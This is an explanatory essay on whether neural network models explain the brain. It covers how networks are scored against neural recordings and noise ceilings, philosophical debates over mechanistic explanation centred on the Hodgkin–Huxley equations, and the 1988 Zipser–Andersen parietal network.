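# When a neural network model explains the brain, and the main objections to such models

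## Prediction, explanation and how a network is compared with a brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Its inventors based the idea loosely on nerve cells, and neuroscientists now use such networks to model the brain. According to Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, researchers use them to model complex behaviour, the varied activity of neurons and the wiring of circuits, among other things. The best-known results come from vision. In 2014, networks trained only to name the objects in photographs predicted the responses of neurons in visual cortex better than hand-designed models did, and comparable results for hearing and language followed. Prediction scores have kept rising with larger networks and more training data, as Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Accuracy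 of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think these results show that the best networks explain how parts of the brain work. Others think the networks only predict what a neuron will do, without explaining why. The disagreement is partly technical, about what researchers measure when they compare a network with a brain, and partly an older philosophical one about what an explanation is.

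### Units, layers and training

A unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. In the most common kind, which Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe for biologists, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

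The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the nonlinear function. A popular choice for f is rectification, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a unit has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of (2 × 3) − (1 × 1) − 1 = 4, so the output is 4. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a total of −1, so the output is 0. We can think of the weights as a template. The closer the pattern of inputs is to the pattern of weights, the larger the total, and the bias sets how close the match must be before the unit responds. The weights stand very roughly for the strengths of a neuron's incoming connections and the output for its firing rate, but the unit leaves out most of what else biologists know about neurons.

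Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, each layer would only multiply its inputs by a matrix. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, a hundred layers could then compute only what a single layer could, as the short primer in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) explains.

Training sets a network's weights. The programmer picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones (often as the sum of the squared differences). An algorithm then repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, over a great many examples. Because nobody chooses the individual weights, a network can be what philosophers call opaque, meaning that someone can read all of its numbers and may still not understand how it works.

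The desired outputs of a task-trained network are the right answers to some task, such as the label "chair" or "motorcycle" for a photograph. According to Grujičić and Illari's *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, most of the landmark studies in vision used task-trained convolutional networks, whose early layers detect simple features such as edges across the whole image and whose later layers combine them into curves and more complicated shapes. Researchers compare such a network with a brain only after training, so any resemblance they find inside it was not a training target. A data-trained network is instead trained to reproduce the recordings themselves, or people's choices in an experiment, so the test is whether it also matches data left out of the training.

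### Scoring a network against a brain

Suppose researchers have recorded a few hundred neurons, or voxels (the small cubes into which a brain scanner divides the brain), while an animal or a person looked at a set of photographs. They then put the same photographs through the network and record the activity of its units. This gives them two tables with one row per photograph. One has a column for each neuron or voxel and the other has a column for each unit, but no one knows which columns correspond, or whether any do.

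Linear predictivity gets round this with a weighted sum of the activities of the network's units. For each neuron, the researchers find the weights with which this sum best reproduces the neuron's responses to some of the photographs. Grujičić and Illari call the result a "synthetic neuron", a term they take from others. The researchers then hold the weights fixed, predict the real neuron's responses to photographs left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

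*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses a method typical of current practice. It takes the activities in every other layer of the network, divides the data into ten parts so that each part serves once as the test, and fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The penalty is needed because a network usually has far more units than the experiment has photographs. Without it, a weighted sum of enough units could reproduce any set of responses, including noise.

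Even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect score, because the same photograph does not draw quite the same response from a neuron twice. The best score that any model could reach is the noise ceiling. Write S for the variance in a neuron's responses that comes from differences between the photographs, and N for the variance of the noise on a single showing. If the experimenter shows each photograph n times and averages the responses, the noise shrinks to N/n, and the share of the variance that a model could explain is

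S / (S + N/n)

If a neuron has signal variance S = 3 and noise variance N = 20, in arbitrary units, and each photograph is shown ten times, the noise variance left in the averages is 2. The total variance is then 5, and the explainable share is 3/5, or 60%. A model that explains 30% of the total variance scores 30/60, or 50%. With forty showings of each photograph, the explainable share would be about 86% and the same model would explain about 43% of the variance, so its score would still be 50%. Dividing by the explainable share corrects for the number of showings, which has nothing to do with the model.

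Most researchers work with correlations, which makes it easy to misjudge how close a model is to the best possible score. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so in the example the model's correlation is about 0.55 (the square root of 0.30) and the highest possible correlation is about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60). Their ratio is 0.71, whose square is again 50%. But 0.60 is also the reliability of the recordings, meaning how well one set of repeats predicts another, and Maier and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that people often mistake this number for the highest possible correlation. Dividing 0.55 by 0.60 gives 0.91, so a model that explains only half of the variance it could explain looks nearly perfect.

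Researchers cannot read S and N directly off the recordings, so they estimate them from repeated showings of the same stimulus or, where nobody saw the same thing twice, from the differences between people. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), for instance, used the variation across participants because none of them met the same stimulus more than once. Estimates made this way go wrong most easily. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the estimators in common use and checked them on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling. When the repeats differ in more than noise, as they do when each "repeat" is another person's brain, the estimates mostly come out too low. A ceiling that is too low makes the model look better than it is, and they suspect that this explains published scores that exceed their own ceilings. They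 recommend reporting a range whenever the estimate is only a lower bound. For the neuron above, the range would be 30% to 50%.

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without matching units to neurons. For every pair of photographs, researchers measure how differently a brain area responds to the two, for example as one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, and they do the same for a layer of the network. Two faces might produce almost the same pattern in the brain area (a dissimilarity of 0.1, say), and a face and a teapot very different ones (0.9). If the layer also responds similarly to the faces and very differently to the teapot, it matches the brain area on these three pictures. The score is the correlation between the two complete lists of dissimilarities. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) used 515 photographs, which make 132,355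 pairs. The noise ceiling in that analysis is the correlation between one person's list and the average list of everyone else, computed for each person and then averaged.

Grujičić and Illari complain that researchers seldom justify their choice of dissimilarity measure, which can matter a good deal. If one photograph evokes the same pattern as another at twice the strength, a correlation treats the two patterns as identical, while Euclidean distance may put them far apart. They have a similar worry about linear predictivity. The weighted sum may draw on unit activities that the network does not use to recognise objects, in which case a good score is poor evidence that the network and the brain recognise objects in the same way.

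### Why a good prediction may explain nothing

For a time, the leading philosophical account made explanation and prediction almost the same thing. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. The same deduction made before the event is a prediction. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, reviews the counterexamples that had accumulated against this view, of which the barometer is the simplest. If a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, anyone can deduce the storm from the reading. But the reading does not explain the storm, since atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, mariners before Newton could predict the tides from the moon without any idea of how the two were connected.

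We can also explain some events that we could not have predicted. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis went untreated, and the untreated syphilis explains it. Yet only about a quarter of such people develop paresis, so the sensible prediction for any one of them is that he will not. Conversely, a description can be accurate without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide's account of a species' appearance. Philosophers call a model that describes or predicts a phenomenon, without describing what produces it, a phenomenal model.

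A network with a high brain score might, like the barometer, predict without explaining. The photographs drive the activity of both the network and the neuron, and two things with a common cause can be correlated regardless of how each works inside.

James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers at length, can make the worry more precise. On Woodward's view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm, so the needle's fall does not cause storms. Papineau (1978) pointed out that the rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. On this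 view, an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different, and it can do so over a wider or narrower range of conditions. Hooke's law, by which the force in a spring is proportional to the stretch, is accurate only up to a certain amount of stretch.

By this standard a network with a high score does rather better than the barometer, because swapping one photograph for another changes a real cause of the neuron's response, and the network predicts the result. The range of swaps it can predict may be narrow, though, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as those used for fitting. The score also doesn't show whether the network could predict the effect of an intervention inside the brain, such as silencing a group of neurons or cutting a connection. A model can predict that effect only if something inside it corresponds to those neurons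 or that connection.

### What an explanatory model owes us

The first demand philosophers make of an explanatory model is that it capture the causal structure of the thing it models. In neuroscience this structure is usually a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation, which together produce the phenomenon. David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned the demand into a rule, the 3M requirement, by which a model explains only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and its dependencies to causal relations among those parts. Some who accept a version of this demand think that networks can meet it. Cao and Yamins (2021), for example, defend some networks as good mechanistic models in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. Other philosophers think that some explanations in biology are not causal, but describe, say, the shape of a network of connections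 and what that shape rules out.

The second demand, that the model be intelligible, so that a person can grasp what its behaviour depends on, is much more contested. *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) illustrates its appeal with a researcher who wants to know which features of a sound the auditory cortex picks out. A network trained to classify natural sounds predicts recordings from the cortex better than any hand-built model, but no one knows which features the network's units respond to either, so the researcher has replaced "one black box with another".

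Salmon objected to the demand on the grounds that people can feel satisfied with a bad explanation and unsatisfied with a good one. Craver writes more bluntly that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". The philosopher Henk de Regt replies, in effect, that what matters is whether scientists can use a theory, not how it makes them feel. Without that ability, he argues, they cannot understand the phenomenon the theory is about. Thompson partly agrees, but notes that the ability varies with training and over time, so a model few people can follow now may be easy for their students. That seems right, and it means a network that fails to meet the demand now may meet it later, though this does not help a researcher who wants to know about the auditory cortex today.

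Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that whether deep neural networks explain is a badly posed question on its own. Craver, who helped formulate the 3M requirement, is one of the paper's nine authors. The paper's test case is the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates, and the group wants five other questions answered first.

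1. What is an explanation? Someone who requires an accurate account of causal structure will count every mismatch between network and brain against the network. Someone who asks only for a gain in understanding, and puts up with some inaccuracy, can count the same network as an explanation.

2. Which phenomenon does the model explain? Object recognition, colour vision and the response of the eye to light call for different explanations, and a network may bear on one of them and be useless for the rest. If a network fails to categorise objects as people do, that is an objection to it as a model of human categorisation, and leaves other uses of networks untouched.

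3. Which features of the model do researchers attribute to the brain? Nobody supposes that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons. Many do suppose that the order of the layers matches the order of the areas, and some of them add that the learning rule is no part of the claim. Experiments can get a grip here. The group cites a study in which activity from early visual areas could stand in for a network's own activity only at a late layer, which counts against a neat match between layers and areas.

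4. How much does the model explain? A taste for ultra-processed food tells you something about a person's weight and leaves plenty out. In the same way a network might get the sequence of processing stages right and the processing at each stage wrong.

5. What must be intelligible, and to whom? It could be the network, or it could be the link between the network and the brain. Linear predictivity shows why these differ: someone might come to understand every unit of a network and still be at a loss about what it means that a weighted sum of thousands of them tracks the firing of one neuron. The answer also depends on who is asking, since people who train networks for a living find them less mysterious than onlookers do.

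## The equations of the nerve impulse and the requirement to describe a mechanism

Philosophers developed the demand for mechanisms by studying a model much older than the neural networks now compared with brains. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical impulse that travels along a nerve fibre when the cell signals. The equations are among the most successful in biology, and the work behind them won the two men a Nobel Prize in 1963. But Hodgkin and Huxley chose three of the variables because they fitted the measurements, without knowing what, if anything, the variables stood for in the nerve. A trained network consists almost entirely of such quantities, so much of the argument about whether the 1952 equations explain the impulse applies to networks too.

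### What the equations contain

At rest, the inside of a nerve fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, sodium ions flow in and drive the voltage up to about +35 mV, and then potassium ions flow out and bring it back down. Hodgkin and Huxley studied this in the giant axon of the squid, a fibre thick enough to take a long electrode inside it. They measured the current crossing the membrane at each voltage using a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value. They repeated the measurements with choline in place of sodium in the sea water, and so worked out how much of the current each ion carried.

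From these records Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, described a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit in which four currents flow side by side:

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)

I is the total current and V is the distance of the voltage from its resting value. The C term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other three terms are versions of Ohm's law, in which a conductance (how easily an ion crosses the membrane) is multiplied by a driving force. For potassium, the driving force is the gap between V and VK, the voltage at which as many potassium ions would enter as leave. gK and gNa are the largest conductances the membrane can reach for potassium and sodium, while n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each conductance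 is available at any moment. The last term covers a small leak of other ions, mainly chloride.

Nearly all of this had a physical reading in 1952. Membranes do store charge, and sodium and potassium do carry the current. The exceptions were n, m and h, and the powers in which they appear. The variable n obeys the equation

dn/dt = αn (1 − n) − βn n

where αn and βn are rates that depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, n settles at αn/(αn + βn). In one fibre, with the voltage 100 mV above rest, the rates were 0.866 and 0.043 per millisecond, so n settled at 0.95. At rest it was 0.315. Since the conductance follows n⁴, the membrane went from about 1% of its largest potassium conductance to about 82%.

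Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it matched how the potassium conductance changes. When the voltage jumps up, the conductance starts to rise only after a delay, but when the voltage drops back, the conductance starts to fall at once. The curve (1 − e⁻ᵗ)⁴ also rises with a delay, and e⁻⁴ᵗ falls without one. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the delay a little better, but they didn't think the improvement worth the complication. The sodium conductance rises and then dies away even while the clamp holds the voltage up. They could have described this with one variable and a more complicated equation, but chose two variables, m and h, because these were easier to work with.

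Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture. Suppose potassium can cross only where four charged particles have gathered at a certain place in the membrane. If n is the proportion of particles in position, n⁴ is the chance of finding all four there. For sodium, three particles must be in position and a fourth, blocking particle must be out of the way, which gives m³h. But they warned that this picture was probably wrong. An earlier one, in which a carrier molecule ferried sodium across the membrane, had already failed because it implied a large outward current before the inward one, and their records showed none. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, none of their papers mentions ion channels, the proteins that let the ions through.

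They then solved the equations for a fibre free of the clamp. The solutions reproduced the shape, height and speed of the impulse, and the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite. They gave a threshold of about 6 mV, compared with about 8 mV in the experiments. The worst failure was that the solutions overestimated the number of potassium ions exchanged per impulse, for which they had no satisfactory explanation. Every constant came from the clamp records, not from the impulses being predicted. Predicting impulses this way is a much harder test than the usual one for networks, which is to predict responses to more photographs of the same sort.

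### Craver's case against the fitted terms

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations include laws of physics, and features of the nerve impulse can be calculated from them, so on Hempel and Oppenheim's account they should be a clear example of an explanation. Carl Craver disagrees. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), he defends Hodgkin and Huxley's own reluctance to call their model an explanation, for reasons he had set out in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006).

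He begins with phenomenal models, which are accurate but explain nothing. Ptolemy's circles upon circles gave the positions of the planets, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, but neither shows why the planets have those positions or why hydrogen emits those wavelengths. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that the models mechanists most often reject are of this kind, with a single principle linking a system's inputs to its outputs and a black box in between.

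A model can also describe a mechanism and still fail to explain a phenomenon, if the mechanism is the wrong one. A slide rule multiplies numbers using logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe how parts might produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe how they do produce it. On his view, only how-actually models explain the phenomenon. Many models fall between the two, because they agree with what is known about the parts but haven't been shown to be correct.

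By these standards the equations for n, m and h are phenomenal, and the picture of moving particles is at most a how-possibly model. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the good fit was no evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change over time, and that very different equations could probably have fit equally well. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that look-up tables could have replaced the equations. An equation also doesn't specify what causes what. We can rearrange the formula for a pendulum to give its length from its period, although the length determines the period.

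In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed the missing mechanism, in which ions pass through protein pores with gates that open and close. For years, prominent scientists at biophysics meetings asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Researchers later isolated the channels, sequenced them, blocked them with drugs, altered them by mutation and recorded from them one at a time. Craver takes this kind of agreement between independent methods as a sign that a part is real and not a convenient fiction.

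He argues that knowing the mechanism gives us more control. The equations show that no impulse will occur if the sodium conductance is zero. But we need to know about the sodium channels to predict that tetrodotoxin, a poison that plugs them, will make the conductance zero, or that cutting the protein chain that holds a ball near a channel's mouth will keep the channel from shutting itself off.

Craver relies heavily on Hodgkin and Huxley's warning, but his critics point to the next paragraph, where the two wrote that they considered it established that changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted. The passages are consistent, because Hodgkin and Huxley thought changes in permeability explained the impulse but did not think they had explained the changes themselves. Craver allows that the equations, together with what physiologists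 already knew about membranes and ions, gave a partial explanation. His flat statement that the equations do not explain the action potential is therefore stronger than his argument supports, though the argument does hold for n, m and h.

Even there, Hodgkin and Huxley were less agnostic than he suggests. The sodium conductance grew about 2.7-fold for every 4 mV. The theory they used gives the same growth for every 25 mV when a single charge moves across the membrane, so whatever moved had to act as though it carried about six charges. They found it "difficult to escape the conclusion" that such a component existed.

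### Levy's reading

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Arnon Levy thinks that leaving out the channels was a strength of the model. He distinguishes a sketch, which has gaps its makers would fill if they could, from an abstraction, which leaves out detail because it doesn't matter to the question. He takes the question to be how molecular events add up to the behaviour of the whole fibre. Answering it requires assuming only that the membrane contains many gates, each either open or closed and each responding to the voltage independently of the others.

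Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 gates and each is independently open with probability 0.5. On average 5,000 are open, and the number typically differs from that by about 50 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1%. With 100 gates it would differ by 10%. So a large number of gates that open and close at random produces a smooth conductance, which n⁴ or m³h can describe as the proportion of gates that are open, without specifying how a gate is built.

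Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out their carrier mechanism, and they knew that warming the fibre made the conductance rise much faster while barely changing its maximum, as expected if the same gates opened sooner. Stronger evidence came in 1980, when Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded from single sodium channels and saw the current switch on and off in random steps. The sum of several hundred such records looked like the smooth current of a whole cell. Levy stresses that none of this required knowing the structure of a channel. Modellers have also extended the equations to other neurons by adding currents, as John Connor and Charles Stevens did in 1971 with a second potassium current for neurons of gastropods (snails and their relatives).

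Levy's reading is shaky as history. He concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the picture of independent gates, and Hodgkin later recalled that they had settled for a "more pedestrian aim" after failing to find the molecular mechanism. But the philosophical point does not depend on their intentions, and it seems right. The equations answer Levy's question, though they leave open how a gate works.

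Pence (2017) argues in *Potential Controversies* that the model is causal and in an important sense explanatory, while Singam and Saraswat side with Craver in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?* (December 2025). They argue that an explanation should help people manipulate the particular thing explained, and that Levy's abstract features serve other purposes, such as building simulations. But those features can also guide manipulation. If the conductance is the sum of many independent gates, then blocking half of them should halve it at any given voltage, which is the kind of prediction Singam and Saraswat ask for.

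### The 3M requirement and the receptive field

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, spell out the 3M requirement as two conditions on explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience:

(a) The model's variables correspond to components of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, their activities and properties, or their organisation.

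(b) Where the model makes one variable depend on another, the dependency corresponds to a causal relation between components.

David Kaplan, who defends the rule for computational models in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), requires only that at least one variable match a part of the mechanism and at least one dependency match a causal relation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations easily meet this requirement, since the voltage, the conductances and the ion currents are all real. Even n partly corresponds to something real, because the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, though they do not travel across the membrane as the imagined particles did. Craver calls this match imperfect and fortuitous. Meeting the requirement therefore tells us little about how much a model explains, and a network might meet it with a single layer that matched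 a single brain area.

One of Kaplan and Craver's test cases is closer to the networks of today. Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. Many of them fire more when light falls on a small central spot and less when it falls on a ring around the spot. The region in which light affects a cell is its receptive field, and since the 1960s researchers have described its shape with a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a broad one:

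R(r) = A exp(−r²/a²) − B exp(−r²/b²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the field, A and B are the heights of the two curves, and a and b are their widths. If A = 10, a = 1, B = 1 and b = 3, light at the centre has an effect of 9, while light at a distance of 2 has an effect of 0.18 − 0.64, or about −0.46. Light over the whole field has a total effect proportional to Aa² − Bb² = 10 − 9 = 1, a tenth of what the narrow curve would give alone. So the cell responds strongly to a small spot and hardly at all to uniform light, as many real cells do.

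On its own, the formula is a phenomenal model, since it summarises how the cell responds to light and leaves out the retina. Suppose a modeller proposes that the narrow curve represents the signals that reach the cell from the light receptors in front of it, and the broad curve represents inhibition that other retinal cells pass sideways. Condition (a) can then be applied. Condition (b) requires the minus sign to represent real inhibition, so blocking the sideways connections should abolish the effect of the ring and spare the effect of the spot. If it does, the same formula becomes part of an explanation. Whether a model explains therefore depends on what its users take it to represent, and on whether they are right.

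### Three kinds of model that do not fit

Some philosophers think the requirement excludes good explanations. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, takes her example from Hodgkin's 1948 work on crab neurons. Some neurons fire slowly when the current injected into them is weak, and faster as it grows. Others start abruptly at a high rate that hardly changes as the current grows. Hodgkin called the gradual kind class I, and researchers have since found it in rat hippocampus, in the motor neurons of crustaceans and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ enormously in their parts. There are over a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel. Why do they all fire in the same way?

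In 1986 the mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell gave an answer. Detailed models of class I neurons all pass from rest to firing by the same route. Each has a resting state and a threshold state on a closed loop, the loop that the neuron travels when it fires. As the current increases, the two states move together, merge and vanish, and the neuron is left running round the loop. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a change of variables turns any one-variable model with this property into a single equation, the canonical model:

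dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ is the neuron's position on the loop, one lap is one impulse, and r represents the input. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) gives dx/dt = x² + r. If r is negative, x can come to rest. If r is positive, x never rests and each lap takes a time of π/√r, so the firing rate is √r/π. The rate rises smoothly from zero and doubles when the input quadruples. This is class I behaviour, and the derivation doesn't refer to any ion channel.

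Ross argues that the equation, together with the proof that so many models reduce to it, explains why such different neurons behave alike. The equation fails the 3M requirement, because θ stands for the state of the whole neuron and r for something that comes from outside it. She classes it with the minimal models of the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, which explain why a pattern appears across many different systems by showing that the differences between them do not affect it. Mechanists can object that the theorem is about models. It applies to a real neuron only if some more detailed model, usually a descendant of Hodgkin and Huxley's, describes that neuron correctly, so the explanation still depends on mapping that detailed model to a mechanism. But a list of one neuron's channels cannot answer Ross's question, which is what neurons with different channels have in common.

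Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related case with operations that recur all over the nervous system. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call these canonical neural computations, and the best known is normalisation, in which the activity of a whole group of neurons divides the response of each one. In a simple form,

response = D / (s + total D of the group)

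where D is the input that drives a neuron and s is a constant. Take a neuron in visual cortex that prefers vertical stripes, with s = 10. If vertical stripes give it a drive of 10 and drive nothing else, it responds at 10/20, or 0.5. Adding horizontal stripes, which drive its neighbours by 10 and the neuron itself not at all, lowers the response to 10/30, or 0.33. Neurons really do show this suppression.

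Different circuits can carry out the division in different ways, so examining one of them tells us little about why the operation is so common. Chirimuuta attributes this to efficient coding, because normalisation lets neurons with a limited range of firing rates transmit more information about the world. This explains the operation by what it is good for, and she compares it to evolutionary and optimality explanations elsewhere in biology.

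Daniel Weiskopf defends psychological models such as Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which divides the ability to hold things in mind into parts such as a "phonological loop" for speech sounds and a "visuospatial sketchpad" for images. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, a post on a philosophy blog, Weiskopf agrees that the parts must be real causes, which experimenters can manipulate and detect by several methods, but the model doesn't specify where in the brain they are. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, he argues that such models are independent of neuroscience in two ways. They can divide the mind in ways that match no division of the brain, and they can explain without any account of how neurons carry them out. He had already applied the argument to object recognition in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, so it is directly relevant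 to networks that name objects.

### How much detail a mechanism needs

Most mechanists reply that they ask for only the relevant parts of a mechanism, and that their critics have misread this as a demand for every part. Craver wrote in 2006 that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". Kaplan did say that adding detail improves an explanation, but he meant detail relevant to the mechanism. In 2013 Levy joined the mechanist William Bechtel in arguing that an explanation can describe only how the parts are connected and leave out what they are made of. Trey Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out. Craver and Kaplan argued in 2020 that more details make an explanation better only if they are relevant.

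A detail is relevant, roughly, if changing it would change the phenomenon. Swapping one potassium channel for another that opens and closes at the same rates would leave the impulse unchanged, so a model of the impulse can ignore the difference. If the channels opened more slowly, the impulse would last longer, so a model of its duration must include their opening rate. Which details are relevant also depends on how precisely we describe the phenomenon. The exact shape of the impulse in a squid at 6°C depends on many details that do not affect whether a neuron is class I.

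This resolves almost all of the disagreement with Levy, since the number of gates and their independence of one another both make a difference to the impulse. It also covers part of Ross's example, because condition (a) allows a variable to stand for a feature of organisation, and a mechanist could count the merging of the resting and threshold states as such a feature. They still disagree about the proof itself. Mechanists can call it a justification for leaving details out, while Ross thinks that showing why the details don't matter is the explanation. Chirimuuta's argument holds up better, because efficient coding explains why neurons normalise at all, and no account of how they do it, detailed or abstract, would explain that. Mechanists can accept this if they give up the claim that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic.

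Weiskopf and the mechanists disagree about what counts as a part of a mechanism. Piccinini replied to the blog post that a mechanistic model may leave out locations, just as it may leave out other details, and other mechanists have allowed that a component can be spread out across the brain. Weiskopf answered that if any scattered and irregular collection of cells can be a component, we learn almost nothing about a system by calling it a mechanism. Another commenter objected to Weiskopf that modellers cannot declare in advance which facts are irrelevant, because parts that interact must be connected somehow, which limits where they can be.

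If a network is judged by linear predictivity, whether it meets condition (a) depends on whether a weighted sum of its units can count as the counterpart of a neuron. Cao and Yamins think it can. Their revised rule for networks, 3M++, requires a model to map to a brain the same way one animal's brain maps to another's.

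## The 1988 network for locating objects in space and the first objections

In 1988 David Zipser, of the University of California, San Diego, and Richard Andersen, a neurophysiologist at MIT, published a network they had trained to work out where an object is relative to the head. The units in its middle layer came to respond much like neurons in area 7a, part of the parietal cortex near the back of the brain, though no one had designed them to. The network was one of the first trained on a task to be compared with recordings from single neurons. Critics soon objected that the training of such networks is biologically implausible, and that a working network is not yet a theory. Both objections are still common.

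### The neurons and the network

When your eyes move, the image of a stationary cup moves across the retina. To reach for the cup, the brain has to combine the position of the image with the position of the eyes. If the head is still, it can do this by adding the two angles. With your eyes turned 20° to the left, an object 30° to the right of the centre of gaze is 10° to the right of straight ahead. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex often have normal visual fields but cannot reach accurately for what they see.

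Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, report how neurons in this region respond. Monkeys with their heads held still looked at nine points in turn, while a light flashed at the same place on the retina each time. Of 87 neurons, 71 responded more or less strongly depending on where the monkey was looking. Yet when the researchers mapped receptive fields at several eye positions, the fields stayed at the same place on the retina. A product describes this well:

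A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

A neuron's firing rate (A) is its response to light at a given place on the retina (W) multiplied by a gain (G) that depends on the direction of gaze. A plot of the responses at the nine eye positions is the neuron's gain field. If the response rises steadily as gaze shifts in one direction, the plot is a tilted plane. When the researchers counted background activity as well as the response to the light, 78% of the cells had planar or largely planar gain fields. They never found a neuron that responded to one place in space wherever the eyes pointed. A single neuron's response is therefore not enough to locate the light, because a moderate response could come from a well-placed light and an unfavourable eye position, or from a poorly placed light and a favourable eye position. Locating the light requires information from many neurons together.

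The network had 100 input units for the retina, in a 10 × 10 grid, each responding most to light at its own spot. Four more input units signalled the position of the eye. Andersen and Zipser modelled both groups on real cells in area 7a, which include some that respond only to light and some that respond only to eye position. All 104 units fed a small hidden layer (nine units in one simulation), which fed two or four output units that had to signal the position of the light relative to the head.

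The researchers started from random weights and trained the network with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for reducing a network's error. After about 1,000 trials, the error was smaller than the 8° between neighbouring spots on the retinal grid, and it kept shrinking.

Nobody had specified what the hidden units should do. After training, they had large receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina, and their responses rose and fell with eye position in a roughly planar way. We can see why from the S-shaped function that turns a unit's total input x into its output:

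output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a hidden unit has a total input of −4 in the dark, and a light adds 2. The output rises by 0.10, from 0.02 to 0.12. If the eye then turns and the eye-position units add another 2, the output is 0.12 in the dark and 0.50 with the light, a rise of 0.38. The same light has nearly four times the effect, although the unit only adds up its inputs, because the output curve gets steeper towards the middle. Beyond the middle, the curve flattens. If a unit has a total input of 0 in the dark, the light raises its output by 0.38, but by only 0.10 if the eye-position units have already added 2. In such a unit, the background activity rises with eye position while the response to light shrinks, as Andersen and Zipser had seen in some neurons.

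### How good the match was and what they inferred from it

*The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989), the final report to the US Air Force, which paid for the work, compares the model's hidden units with the neurons. When background activity was counted, all the hidden units and about 80% of the neurons had planar gain fields. When only the response to light was counted, 55% of the neurons had them. The share of hidden units was then 78% if the output units rose or fell steadily with position, and 36% if each output unit preferred a particular place.

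None of the hidden units, however, had the peaked gain fields found in about a fifth of the neurons, and Andersen and Zipser suggested that these cells might not take part in the transformation. The comparison of receptive fields is also weaker than it looks, because three of the most irregular model fields that Zipser shows beside the recordings come from untrained units with random weights. Training mostly smoothed the fields, so learning the task does little to explain why the network resembles the most irregular neurons.

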